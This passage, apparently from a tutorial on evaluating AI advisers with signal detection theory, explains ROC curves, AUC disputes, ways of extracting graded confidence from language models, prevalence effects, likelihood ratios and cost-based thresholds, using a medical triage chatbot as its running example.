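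Only the order of the scores matters. Squaring all nine would leave the curve and the AUC unchanged, so neither depends on calibration. They don't depend on the system's own threshold either, which appears as a single point on the curve, the operating point. If this system sends only callers who score above 0.65, it misses half the emergencies, but the curve shows that a lower threshold would catch all four at the price of two false alarms. If the curve had followed the diagonal, no threshold would have helped. (Which point is best depends on what the errors cost, a later subject.)

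Coarse answers can hide good evidence. Suppose the same system reports only "high" for scores above 0.5 and "low" for the rest, so that many pairs are tied. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, recommends drawing a straight diagonal segment across tied scores, which counts each tie as half a win. The AUC then falls to 0.65, although the system's evidence has not changed. Adding a "medium" level for scores between 0.25 and 0.5 brings it back to 0.80. Counting ties as losses would give the two-level version an AUC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing, so evaluators need to report how they treat ties.

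### When evidence varies more in one group

With several points on the curve, an evaluator can test whether the two evidence distributions are equally wide. Put the average negative case at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the average positive case at μ with a standard deviation of σ. A threshold at t then gives z(FA) = −t and z(H) = (μ − t)/σ. Combining the two gives

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) · z(FA).

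If both distributions are normal, the z-ROC, a plot of z(H) against z(FA), is a straight line. Its slope, s, is 1/σ, the spread of the negative cases divided by the spread of the positive cases. A slope below 1 means that the positive cases vary more.

When the slope is not 1, d′ changes with the threshold, as Kornbrot notes. The usual replacement is d_a, which divides the distance between the two averages by a kind of average of the two spreads:

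d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s · z(FA)].

When the slope is 1, d_a equals d′. The area under the ROC curve is AUC = Φ(d_a/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

Advisers A and B from the previous section show how much the slope matters. A had a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40, B had rates of 0.60 and 0.05, and both had a d′ of 1.90.

| Spread of emergencies compared with minor complaints | Slope s | A: d_a (AUC) | B: d_a (AUC) |
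|---|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 2 | 1.36 (0.83) | 2.24 (0.94) |
| Equal | 1 | 1.90 (0.91) | 1.90 (0.91) |
| One and a half times as wide | 0.67 | 2.13 (0.93) | 1.59 (0.87) |

Their rates fit all three rows equally well. A discriminates better than B if emergencies vary more than minor complaints, which seems plausible because some heart attacks are textbook cases and others look like tiredness. A second point from each adviser, at a different threshold, would be enough to estimate the slope of its line, and a third would start to test whether the line is straight.

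### Curves that cross, and a dispute about AUC

Unequal slopes also make curves cross. Suppose two more invented advisers, D and E, both have an AUC of 0.86, but D's slope is 0.6 and E's is 1.2.

| False-alarm rate | D's hit rate | E's hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 38% |
| 24% | 79% | 79% |
| 40% | 86% | 91% |

A service that can tolerate few false alarms should choose D, and one that can tolerate many should choose E. The AUCs don't show this difference because they are equal. One remedy is to use a partial area, which covers only the false-alarm rates that the service would accept. For false-alarm rates between 0% and 10%, D's average hit rate is about 57% and E's is about 35%.

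Hand acknowledges the problem of crossing curves but considers another one more serious. For any given relative seriousness of the two kinds of error, some threshold minimizes the total harm. An evaluator who doesn't know the relative seriousness could average that minimum harm over a range of plausible values. Hand proves that AUC is equivalent to such an average, but with weights that depend on the scores of the system under test, even though the harm of a missed emergency doesn't depend on which software missed it. In one of his examples, two curves both have an AUC of 0.75, but the weight on the two errors being equally serious is about 0.7 for the first curve and zero for the second.

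Hand's alternative, the H measure (unrelated to the hit rate), uses the same weights for every system. On a small set of bank customers, one model had the lower AUC (0.567 against 0.591) but the higher H measure (0.038 against 0.035). Both models were barely better than guessing, so this example shows only that the two measures can disagree, not that they often do.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that AUC means the same thing for every system when it measures ranking. They also trace Hand's result to his assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs, which they think too optimistic. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen case, and every balance of costs and case proportions is equally likely, the expected loss is

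1/4 + (1 − AUC)/2,

whatever the system.

In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) reply that the objection holds even when costs are left out. Averaging the share of correct decisions over thresholds gives AUC only if the distribution of thresholds differs from system to system. They accept AUC for a screening service that must select a fixed proportion of people, such as a clinic with limited places, because the threshold then has to depend on the scores. Even there, AUC treats every proportion as equally likely, which they consider unrealistic. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) argue more generally that different measures correspond to different ways of choosing a threshold, and that the evaluator should pick the way that fits what is known about the conditions of use.

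An evaluator needs only the ranking interpretation to tell poor discrimination from a misplaced threshold, and both sides can accept that interpretation. Hand's objection matters more to a hospital choosing between two systems. The hospital should compare the curves at the false-alarm rates it could tolerate and give little weight to a small difference in AUC.

### Getting a graded score out of a language model

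A chatbot that writes "go to hospital" gives no score, so the evaluator has to obtain one. If the chatbot also states its confidence, the evaluator can use Kornbrot's coding for psychology experiments to combine the answer and the confidence into a single scale. "Wait, 90% sure" goes at one end, "hospital, 90% sure" goes at the other, and unsure answers of both kinds go in the middle.

Most research on such scores tests whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUCs below therefore measure the quality of the confidence scores, not the quality of triage, which requires separating emergencies from minor complaints.

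**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each candidate a probability. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of "Yes" is a finely graded score that takes little computation to obtain. But some companies' interfaces don't return these probabilities, and when advice is written in free prose, no single token determines the answer.

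The probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the prompt. The average AUC of the token probabilities was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models' stated confidence had an AUC of 0.70, so which method looked better depended on the prompt. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Evaluators should therefore read token probabilities under the prompt that the deployed system will use.

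**Stated probabilities.** Asking for a number works with any chatbot, but the numbers cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions, and it was right on only 79% of those. The numbers still ranked answers fairly well, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.88.

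Small models can be much worse. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 87% to 97% of ratings were at the top of the scale, so the AUCs of 0.53 to 0.68 depended on the few ratings below it. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the small models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Overconfidence of that size is a calibration fault and need not harm the ranking, but giving most answers the top rating does, because answers with the same rating can't be ranked against each other.

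Some replies contain no usable number. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that on a multiple-choice test in African languages, prompts for stated confidence produced more unreadable answers than prompts for token probabilities. The stated numbers also ranked answers less well than token probabilities did, including in English. Discarding the unreadable replies could make a system look better than it is if they come mostly from hard cases.

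Even so, a model's stated confidence is more than a rounded token probability. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a Gemma model's internal activity just after its answer accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities left unexplained or could not uniquely explain. This suggests combining stated confidence with token probabilities.

**Repeated sampling.** The evaluator can ask the same question several times and use the share of "Yes" replies as the graded answer. Four replies allow only five shares, and a model that gives the same reply each time a question is repeated provides no grading.

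Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared these methods using the model Qwen3-32B on four text-labelling tasks. They also tried a combination that replaces each digit of the stated number with an average of the possible digits, weighted by their token probabilities. If the model assigns 70% probability to 95 and 30% to 85, the score becomes 92.

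| Score | AUC | Share of scores at the five commonest values | Cost compared with a bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of four repeated answers | 0.57 | 100% | 4.0 times |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.62 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Stated number | 0.66 | 92% | 1.7 times |
| Stated number weighted by token probabilities | 0.67 | 1% | 1.7 times |

The weighting hardly improves the AUC, but it gives a developer many more thresholds to choose from. On one task, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence levels. Withholding its least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate, and the next threshold withheld 39.7%. With the weighted score, withholding 28.1% was enough to reach 98%.

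Comparisons between methods are also fragile when scores take only a few distinct values. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods on a related measure, the area under a plot of accuracy against the share of answers withheld. Repeated sampling, which gave only a few points on the plot, ranked first when they joined those points with sloping lines and last when they used steps.

**Ordered answers.** A triage chatbot can choose from levels such as "stay at home", "see a doctor this week", "see a doctor today" and "go to hospital now". Each boundary between neighbouring levels gives one point on the curve, so four levels give three points. This method suits triage because the levels are the advice itself. It fails if nearly every case lands on one level, and an unfamiliar scale can also disrupt the answers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation*, when models were prompted to choose one of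 ten confidence categories, most models' accuracy fell from 59–76% to below 5%, though one model still answered 65% of questions correctly. Confidence ratings in psychiatric triage, discussed later, were also uninformative.

### Temperature changes more than the threshold

In the experiment on factual questions mentioned earlier, Cacioli tested whether changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, could move a threshold and trace an ROC curve. The experiment used three small models, seven temperatures and 168,000 trials. Cacioli counted right answers as positive cases and wrong answers as negative ones, and used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the graded score.

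Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the threshold, but it also raised the AUC on trivia questions, from 0.62 to 0.76 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 0.75 to 0.86 for the base version of Llama-3-8B (the version without training to follow instructions). Meanwhile, the models' accuracy fell. Temperature changes which answers a model writes, so each setting produces a different set of right and wrong answers to tell apart. In triage, the emergencies stay the same at every temperature, so the effect on discrimination could well be different.

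The slopes of the z-ROC lay between 0.52 and 0.84, so confidence varied more among right answers than among wrong ones. A follow-up with a fourth model, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), found that the automatic marking had rejected many right answers that sat inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's right answers. With corrected marking, the slopes at a temperature of 1 ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 on trivia, and the base model's confidence varied more among wrong answers than among right ones. The correction changed these slopes very little, so most of the difference from the first study probably comes from how the two analyses grouped the scores and fitted the line. The spread of confidence does seem to differ between right and wrong answers, but the size and direction of the difference depend on the model and the method.

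The temperature result also weakened. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, how much confidence indicated about correctness changed clearly only in the base model and stayed nearly flat in the other three. A developer who changes the temperature should measure the curve again, because it may have changed.

Under the new marking, Llama-3-8B-Instruct leads Mistral-7B-Instruct on both AUC (0.83 against 0.79) and d_a (1.35 against 1.12), which helps with the comparison left open earlier. Cacioli warns that some marking errors remain, so small differences between models still deserve caution.

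### Knowing when an answer is wrong

Psychologists call the ability to tell cases apart type 1 discrimination, and the ability to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones type 2, or metacognitive, discrimination. A chatbot might misjudge many heart attacks but say "I'm not sure" in exactly those cases. Moving its threshold would help little, but passing the cases it is unsure about to a nurse could help a lot. In Cacioli's follow-up, keeping only the more confident half of the base Llama model's answers raised accuracy from 48% to 74%. For Gemma-2-9B, whose confidence was the least informative, accuracy rose from 63% to 80%.

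Type 2 scores are hard to compare between models because they depend partly on type 1 discrimination. A model with clearer evidence about the cases also has clearer evidence about which of its answers are right. Meta-d′ puts type 2 performance on the same scale as d′. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. If a model's decisions have a d′ of 2.0 and its ratings have a meta-d′ of 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, which means the ratings have lost some of the information behind the decisions.

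*Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The methods section gives 20,000 sentences for the first task and 10,000 for each of the others, but a figure caption gives a tenth as many.

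The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's ratings carried useful information, but less than its decisions did. On the first task, the three models had similar d′, but GPT-5's M-ratio was 0.16 higher than DeepSeek's, and Mistral's was 0.20 higher than DeepSeek's. On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, but the differences in M-ratio were too uncertain to matter in practice. A model can therefore be much better at a task without being clearly better at judging its own answers.

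Meta-d′ requires a choice between two answers, as in these three tasks. Cacioli argues that it has no clear meaning for open-ended questions, where every trial produces some answer and there is no yes-or-no decision to calculate d′ from. Calculating both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness pushes the M-ratio towards 1, whatever the model's real ability.

This affects a recommendation by Dai and Wang, who found that a 0-to-20 scale gave higher M-ratios than the usual 0-to-100 scale in every model, and that a 0-to-5 scale gave the lowest meta-d′. Their simplified calculation takes both quantities from confidence ratings, which is close to what Cacioli warns against. The 0-to-20 scale may well be better, but a developer should check by comparing AUCs on the system's own cases.

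### Raising the stakes in the prompt

The remaining way to get several points is to keep the yes-or-no answer and vary how the prompt describes the consequences of errors. One version might include a warning that a missed emergency could be fatal, and another a note that the hospital is full. Each version gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate.

Servajean and Servajean tried this with the same models and tasks. The prompt described one answer, the other, or neither as high-risk. GPT-5 shifted its threshold in the right direction on every task, with c below −0.6 when one answer was high-risk and above +0.6 when the other was. DeepSeek and Mistral mostly shifted in the right direction too, though some shifts were small or uncertain. The experiment tested the direction of the shifts but not whether their size suited the stakes.

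A prompt urging caution worked less well on the smaller models in Cacioli's first study. It barely moved their thresholds, but it made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse 10.6% of questions and reduced discrimination in both instruction-trained models.

Even for GPT-5, d′ on the deleted-word task differed by 41% between the neutral prompt and one of the risk prompts. The warning may have changed how the model read the sentences. If the two evidence distributions have unequal widths, a shift in the threshold alone could also have changed d′. Collecting graded scores under each prompt would help distinguish these explanations, because changing only the threshold leaves the ROC curve unchanged.

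## Likelihood ratios and the effect of prevalence

Hit rates and false-alarm rates describe how likely each kind of advice is, given what is wrong with the caller. The caller has to work out how likely an emergency is, given the advice. That likelihood depends on the adviser's two rates and on prevalence (also called the base rate), which is the share of positive cases among all cases.

### From a recommendation to a probability

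The likelihood ratio of a recommendation is its probability in a positive case divided by its probability in a negative case. The ratio is LR+ = H/FA for a recommendation to act and LR− = (1 − H)/(1 − FA) for a recommendation not to act. A ratio of 1 means that the advice carries no information.

Suppose N people call and a share p of them have an emergency. The system sends p·N·H people with emergencies to hospital, along with (1 − p)·N·FA people with minor complaints. Dividing the emergencies by the minor complaints gives the odds of an emergency among the people it sends:

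posterior odds = p/(1 − p) × H/FA = prior odds × LR+.

This is Bayes' theorem in odds form. For people whom the system advises to wait, LR− replaces LR+. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

Adviser A from the earlier sections has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, so its LR+ is 2.375. If half of all callers have an emergency, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are 2.375, a probability of 70%. If 2% have one, the prior odds are 2/98, or 0.0204, and the posterior odds are 0.048, a probability of 4.6%. The medical term for this probability is positive predictive value.

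| Adviser | LR+ | LR− | Chance of an emergency after "hospital", 50% prevalence | The same, 2% prevalence | Chance of an emergency after "wait", 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.08 | 70% | 4.6% | 0.17% |
| B | 12 | 0.42 | 92% | 20% | 0.85% |
| C | 3.4 | 0.29 | 78% | 6.6% | 0.59% |

Out of 10,000 callers at 2% prevalence, 200 have an emergency. A sends 190 of them to hospital, along with 3,920 of the 9,800 callers who don't have one. B sends 120 callers with an emergency and 490 without, and C sends 155 and 2,205. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, on tuberculosis testing, makes the general point that, for any given pair of test rates, prevalence determines how many cases are missed and how many healthy people are treated.

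Even B's advice to go to hospital is wrong four times out of five. For an adviser to be right more often than wrong at 2% prevalence, its LR+ has to exceed 49. With a hit rate of 95%, that means a false-alarm rate below 1.9%. Under the equal-variance Gaussian model, this takes a d′ of about 3.7, nearly twice that of A or B. (Whether a service should mind being wrong so often depends on what the errors cost.)

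A and B have the same d′ but different LR+, so LR+ alone does not measure discrimination. Raising the threshold increases both likelihood ratios, which makes "hospital" stronger evidence of an emergency and "wait" weaker reassurance. All three advisers look safe in the last column of the table, but an adviser that told everyone to wait would also be right 98% of the time.

The two small models compared earlier on the tool-use benchmark When2Call show the same drop. Gemma-2-9b's true and false positive rates of about 40% and 10% give an LR+ of 4, and Phi-3.5-mini's 86% and 58% give 1.5. In the benchmark, 35% of questions need the tool, and about 69% of gemma-2-9b's calls and 45% of Phi-3.5-mini's are right. If only 5% of an assistant's requests needed a tool, and the requests were of the same kinds, about 17% of gemma-2-9b's calls and 7% of Phi-3.5-mini's would be right.

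### The likelihood ratio of a single score

Each value of a graded score has its own likelihood ratio, which is the height of the positive curve at that score divided by the height of the negative curve. This ratio equals the slope of the ROC curve at the point where the threshold is set to that score. If the two heights at score t are f₁(t) and f₀(t), lowering the threshold from t by a tiny amount dt raises the hit rate by f₁(t)·dt and the false-alarm rate by f₀(t)·dt, so the ROC curve rises f₁(t)/f₀(t) for each unit it moves to the right. The ratio at the system's own threshold is β.

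LR+ is the slope of the straight line from the bottom left corner of the graph to the operating point, so it averages over every score above the threshold. B's recommendation has an LR+ of 12, which implies a 20% chance of an emergency at 2% prevalence. But a caller who only just crosses B's threshold has a ratio of 3.75 and a 7% chance, while a caller whose evidence is three standard deviations above the average minor complaint has a ratio of 49 and a 50% chance. B gives both callers the same advice. A service that has the score but passes on only the recommendation discards information that could decide whom a nurse sees first.

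Likelihood ratios from separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied if the pieces are independent among positive cases and among negative cases. If A and B both recommended hospital and their recommendations met this condition, the combined ratio of 28.5 would raise a 2% chance to 37%. Two chatbots that read the same description probably don't meet it, because a vague or misleading description tends to mislead both.

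### Accuracy depends on prevalence

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases the adviser gets right, is p·H + (1 − p)(1 − FA). It changes with prevalence unless the hit rate equals one minus the false-alarm rate, as it does for adviser C.

| Adviser | Accuracy at 2% prevalence | At 50% | At 90% | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 77.5% | 91.5% | 1.90 |
| B | 94% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 1.90 |
| C | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 1.51 |
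| Always "wait" | 98% | 50% | 10% | 0 |

An evaluator who ranked the four by accuracy at 2% prevalence would put the recorded message first. By contrast, d′, c and AUC don't depend on prevalence, because they are calculated from rates within each group of cases. One set of texts in *Represented but misread* has 239 messages by AI and 61 by people, which affects only the precision of its d′ and AUC.

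In the calculations so far, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stay fixed. Even so, a smaller share of positive results are correct when prevalence is lower, which may be all someone means by saying that a test "does worse at low prevalence". But the rates can also change as positives become rarer, either because the cases are different or because the judge has moved the threshold. People attribute all three effects to prevalence, but each calls for a different response.

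### When the cases change too

Sick patients at a clinic that sees few of them usually differ from those at a clinic that sees many, and are often at an earlier or milder stage of disease. Medical researchers call the resulting change in a test's rates a spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. About 10% of the doctor's patients with coughs and colds have a bacterial infection.

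One report on the test compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic. The hit rate was 97% and the false-alarm rate 3%. At those rates, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection for the doctor's own patients. In another report, on the general population, the rates were 72% and 8%, which lower the chance to 50%. Both calculations use the same prior odds, but the test's measured discrimination differs, with a d′ of about 3.8 in the hospital study and 2.0 in the general population. The doctor never has to distinguish orthopaedic patients with no cough from people with bad throat infections, which is an easy comparison.

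Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simulation. Many diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale, as diabetes is by blood glucose, and tests measure the underlying value with some error. A test mostly misclassifies people close to the cutoff. When the whole population shifts towards health, most of the remaining sick people are only just past the cutoff, so the test misses a larger share of them. Most healthy people are now far from the cutoff, so the false-alarm rate falls. In the simulation, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate varied by around 30 percentage points and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

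This can mislead an evaluator who is looking for a misplaced threshold. The hit rate and false-alarm rate both fall, as they would with a stricter cutoff, even though the cutoff hasn't changed. Prevalence alone doesn't determine these rates. At 20% prevalence, the simulated test had a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5% in a population with many borderline people, compared with 98% and 1% where sick and healthy people formed two well-separated groups.

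Real tests vary in this way too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for heart disease whose LR+ was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which found that a test's rates were associated with prevalence. But the rates can change without changing what a result means. Elie and Coste (*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, 2008) reserve the term "spectrum bias" for changes that also affect the likelihood ratios. A test with true-positive and false-positive rates of 80% and 20% in one group and 60% and 15% in another has an LR+ of 4 in both, so a positive result is equally strong evidence in each, although a negative result is not.

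The same problem arises when evaluators test a chatbot on written cases. The three teams in the earlier example, whose different cases gave one adviser three values of c, would also have measured d′ values of 3, 2 and 2. If test designers take their emergencies from textbooks and their minor complaints from people who are plainly well, they will probably overstate how well a chatbot distinguishes emergencies from minor complaints among the people who write to it.

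### Judges who move the threshold

People looking for something rare tend to demand more evidence before they report it. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in visual search in 2005. In their 2007 experiments, people searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives, and they missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did. In experiments like these, miss rates rise from about 10% to 30% or 40% as targets become rare.

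In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the effect in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. No radiologist reported noticing. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, at a prevalence of 50%.

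| Setting | Prevalence | Cancers missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | about 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The values in the last two columns come from applying the equal-variance formulas to the published rates. They suggest that the threshold shifted by 0.44 and discrimination fell by 0.42. With 50 cancers, the clinic's d′ alone has a margin of error of about ±0.54, so the drop in discrimination could easily be chance. The false-alarm rates don't differ significantly either. The two settings also differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew in the laboratory that no patient depended on them, but Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there.

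*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. When targets were rare, the criterion c was higher by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity, d′, differed by 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in c, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The average shift in c may therefore be overestimated, but it is large enough that correcting for these problems probably wouldn't eliminate it.

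The shift was also about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without that feedback, the shift can reverse. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked 51 people whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% partway through. People became more reluctant to say "blue" when they got feedback and more willing to say it when they didn't. Their d′ hardly changed in either condition. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are now false alarms. When they repeated the experiment with shapes, the reversal appeared only in people whose first session was the one without feedback.

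Some explanations for missed rare targets do not involve a threshold on the evidence. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses are hasty key presses, which people catch if they can correct their last response. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that even with this option, people often miss some kinds of rare target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence.

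Lapses would change both c and d′. If a person with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% answered "nothing there" without looking on a fifth of trials, the rates would fall to 72% and 8%, c would rise from 0 to 0.41, and d′ would fall from 2.6 to 2.0. The absence of a reliable change in d′ across 62 comparisons is therefore hard to reconcile with lapses as the main cause in general, although they may well dominate in long, boring tasks. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Without false-alarm rates for the two groups of items, we cannot tell whether the gap comes from discrimination, the threshold or both.

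A chatbot that handles each caller in a separate conversation doesn't get bored or keep count of how often it has recommended hospital. Prevalence can still affect it through its training data or instructions. Training that marks every answer right or wrong resembles the feedback condition, so a training set with few emergencies might well raise the chatbot's threshold for recommending hospital.

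### Telling a language model the base rate

*Represented but misread* tested whether stating the prevalence in the prompt affects how models judge who wrote a German text. The prompt gave the share of AI-written texts in the study as about 20%, 50% or 80%. The experiment covered six open base models and the assistants their developers had made from them by post-training.

The score for each text was the natural logarithm of the odds that the model gave to "AI" over "human". In logarithms, Bayes' theorem is a sum:

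log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds from 1/4 to 4. A judge who believed the stated share would therefore raise every text's score by ln 16, or about 2.77.

| Judge | Shift in log-odds | The odds of "AI" multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 2.77 | 16 |
| Six base models | 0.18 to 1.40 | 1.2 to 4.1 |
| Five post-trained models | 3.67 to 10.93 | 39 to 56,000 |
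| OLMo 3 Think (post-trained) | 1.21 | 3.4 |

The base models underused the stated share, and most of the assistants overused it. The base models did shift all texts by nearly the same amount, as the theorem requires, but in the post-trained models the shift varied considerably from text to text.

The size of the overreaction is less certain than its direction. When the prompt named the human share before the AI share, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B and from 5.39 to 4.37 in OLMo 2, but both shifts were still too large. Post-trained models also gave more extreme odds in response to differences between texts, not only in response to the base rate. Relative to each model's own spread of scores, the base rate gained weight after post-training in five of the six families. With the human share first, it gained weight in only one of the three families tested, Gemma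 3 4B.

Stating a base rate mainly shifted the threshold, as signal detection theory predicts. The criterion c moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it could not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. Changes in discrimination, d′, averaged 0.14 and had no consistent direction.

The experiment gives triage services a reason to distrust prompt lines such as "only 2% of callers have an emergency". An assistant that overreacts to this line as strongly as most of the tested models did could end up recommending hospital only for the most obvious cases. The models were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the task was far from medicine, so a larger medical chatbot may behave differently. Its developers can test this by running the same cases with and without the line.

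### What a balanced benchmark can support

Many benchmarks contain about as many positive cases as negative ones, although positives such as emergencies and dangerous requests are rare in use. A balanced test is still a sensible way to measure discrimination, because evaluators don't have to go through thousands of easy negatives to find a handful of positives. The resulting d′ and AUC apply at any prevalence as long as the kinds of cases stay the same. Accuracy and the share of recommendations that are correct depend on prevalence, but an evaluator can recalculate both from the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and an estimate of prevalence in use.

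The result of that recalculation depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Suppose B raises 5 false alarms in 100 negative test cases. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 1.6% to 11%. Even if its hit rate is exactly 60%, the share of its hospital recommendations that would be right at 2% prevalence could be anywhere from 10% to 43%. With 50 false alarms in 1,000 negative cases, the range narrows to between 16% and 25%. Scarce positives usually limit the precision of d′, but a benchmark may need many more negatives than positives to predict how often advice will be right in a population with few emergencies.

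No recalculation can correct for testing on the wrong kinds of cases. Usher-Smith and colleagues warn that adjusting predictive values for prevalence only partly accounts for differences between populations, and they recommend testing on people like those who will use the test. A benchmark of textbook heart attacks and stubbed toes makes a chatbot look better than it is, while When2Call may make models look worse than they would with ordinary requests, because many of its wrong tools are deliberate near misses.

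The model's threshold may also shift in deployment if the prompt says that emergencies are rare, or if developers retrain the model on records in which they are. The benchmark's hit rate and false-alarm rate would then no longer apply, even if discrimination were unchanged. Comparing the model's responses with expert judgements on a sample of real conversations would reveal such a shift, but at 2% prevalence, finding 100 emergencies takes about 5,000 conversations. It is easier to run the benchmark's cases under the deployed prompt, which shows whether the threshold has moved but not whether the cases are realistic.

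## Where costs put the right threshold

The right threshold for an adviser depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm and on how common emergencies are. Given both, decision theory gives the exact threshold and how much harm a different one would do.

### The break-even probability

Let C_miss be the cost of missing an emergency and C_FA the cost of a false alarm, each compared with giving the same caller the right advice. Suppose a caller has a probability p of having an emergency. Sending the caller to hospital is a mistake only if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·C_FA. Advising the caller to wait has an expected cost of p·C_miss. Sending is better when p·C_miss is larger than (1 − p)·C_FA, which rearranges to

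p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the adviser should recommend hospital above a probability of 1/6, or 0.17. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.09. An adviser that follows this rule will be wrong about most of the borderline callers it sends to hospital, because ten needless trips are no worse than one missed emergency.

The rule can also be used to calculate the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. The radiologist in the earlier example who orders more tests at a 5% chance of cancer is acting as if a missed cancer were 19 times as bad as a needless alarm. Lowering the threshold to 2% would raise that ratio to 49.

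Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a version of this rule for medical treatment in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of testing first. The doctor withholds treatment below one probability, treats without testing above a higher one, and tests in between. For a chatbot, the test might be a follow-up question or a call from a nurse.

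Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the same threshold for machine learning. He notes that costs need not be money, and that the costs of the four outcomes affect the decision only through a single number. He also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Suppose a hospital visit costs one unit for anybody and an untreated emergency costs 11. A miss avoids the cost of a visit, so C_miss is 10, not 11.

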